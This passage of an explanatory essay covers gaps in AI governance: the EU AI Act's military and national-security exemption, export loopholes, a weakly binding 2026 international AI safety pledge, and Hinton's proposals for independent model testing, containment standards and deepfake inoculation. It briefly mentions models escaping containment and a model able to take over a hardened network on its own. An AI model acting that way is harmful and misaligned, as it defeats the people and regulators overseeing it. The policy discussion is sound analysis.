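Lawmakers have often left military and security agencies out of their rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. Hinton complained about this "little clause" in his 2024 talk. EU governments had a legal reason for the exemption, since the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state.

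Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies if an army passes its face recognition software to the police for ordinary investigations. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally requires prior approval from a court or an independent authority. These rules can restrain a police force in a country with working courts. A government that wants to avoid them has a reason to call its surveillance a matter of national security, so someone has to be able to challenge that claim.

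The Act also applies only to AI that companies sell or use in the EU, so a European company could build a system for a foreign secret police that no European police force could lawfully use. Separate EU rules cover exports of some surveillance technology, but they work only if officials recognise the product and refuse an export licence.

International agreements on AI in general are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts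 could be useful, as OpenAI's tip about Kenya was, but neither promise stops a government that signed from using AI against its own citizens.

### What Hinton proposes

Hinton now asks for more than voluntary promises. After briefing US senators in September 2026, he said the government needed independent evaluators to test AI models. He said the senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which checks the safety of medicines. Ma also reports his view that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures.

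These measures are better suited to preventing accidents and loss of control than misuse by governments. The FDA checks that a medicine is safe when patients take it as directed, but this doesn't prevent someone from using it as a poison. Testing could still reduce some misuse. If evaluators found that a model could take over a hardened network without help, a regulator could delay its release or require stronger safeguards, making it harder for criminals and foreign spies to get. But the regulator's own government could still use the model, and would know from the tests what it could do.

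Evaluators could check their own government better if they could also examine its systems and report to parliament or the courts. Containment standards would need to cover military laboratories as well as companies' laboratories. An international body would need access to secret government sites, and the countries with the most advanced programmes would have the most to hide.

Hinton has also suggested a way to protect elections that needs no cooperation from the bad actor. He would show voters fake videos that end with a notice that they are fake, so that people learn how convincing such videos can be. A related 2022 study by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues offers modest support. YouTube users who watched short videos explaining common manipulation tricks became about 5 per cent better at recognising those tricks. Hinton's method could work against a domestic politician as well as a foreign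 government, as long as broadcasters are free to show the videos. It could also backfire by making people doubt genuine recordings, including those that show officials abusing their power.
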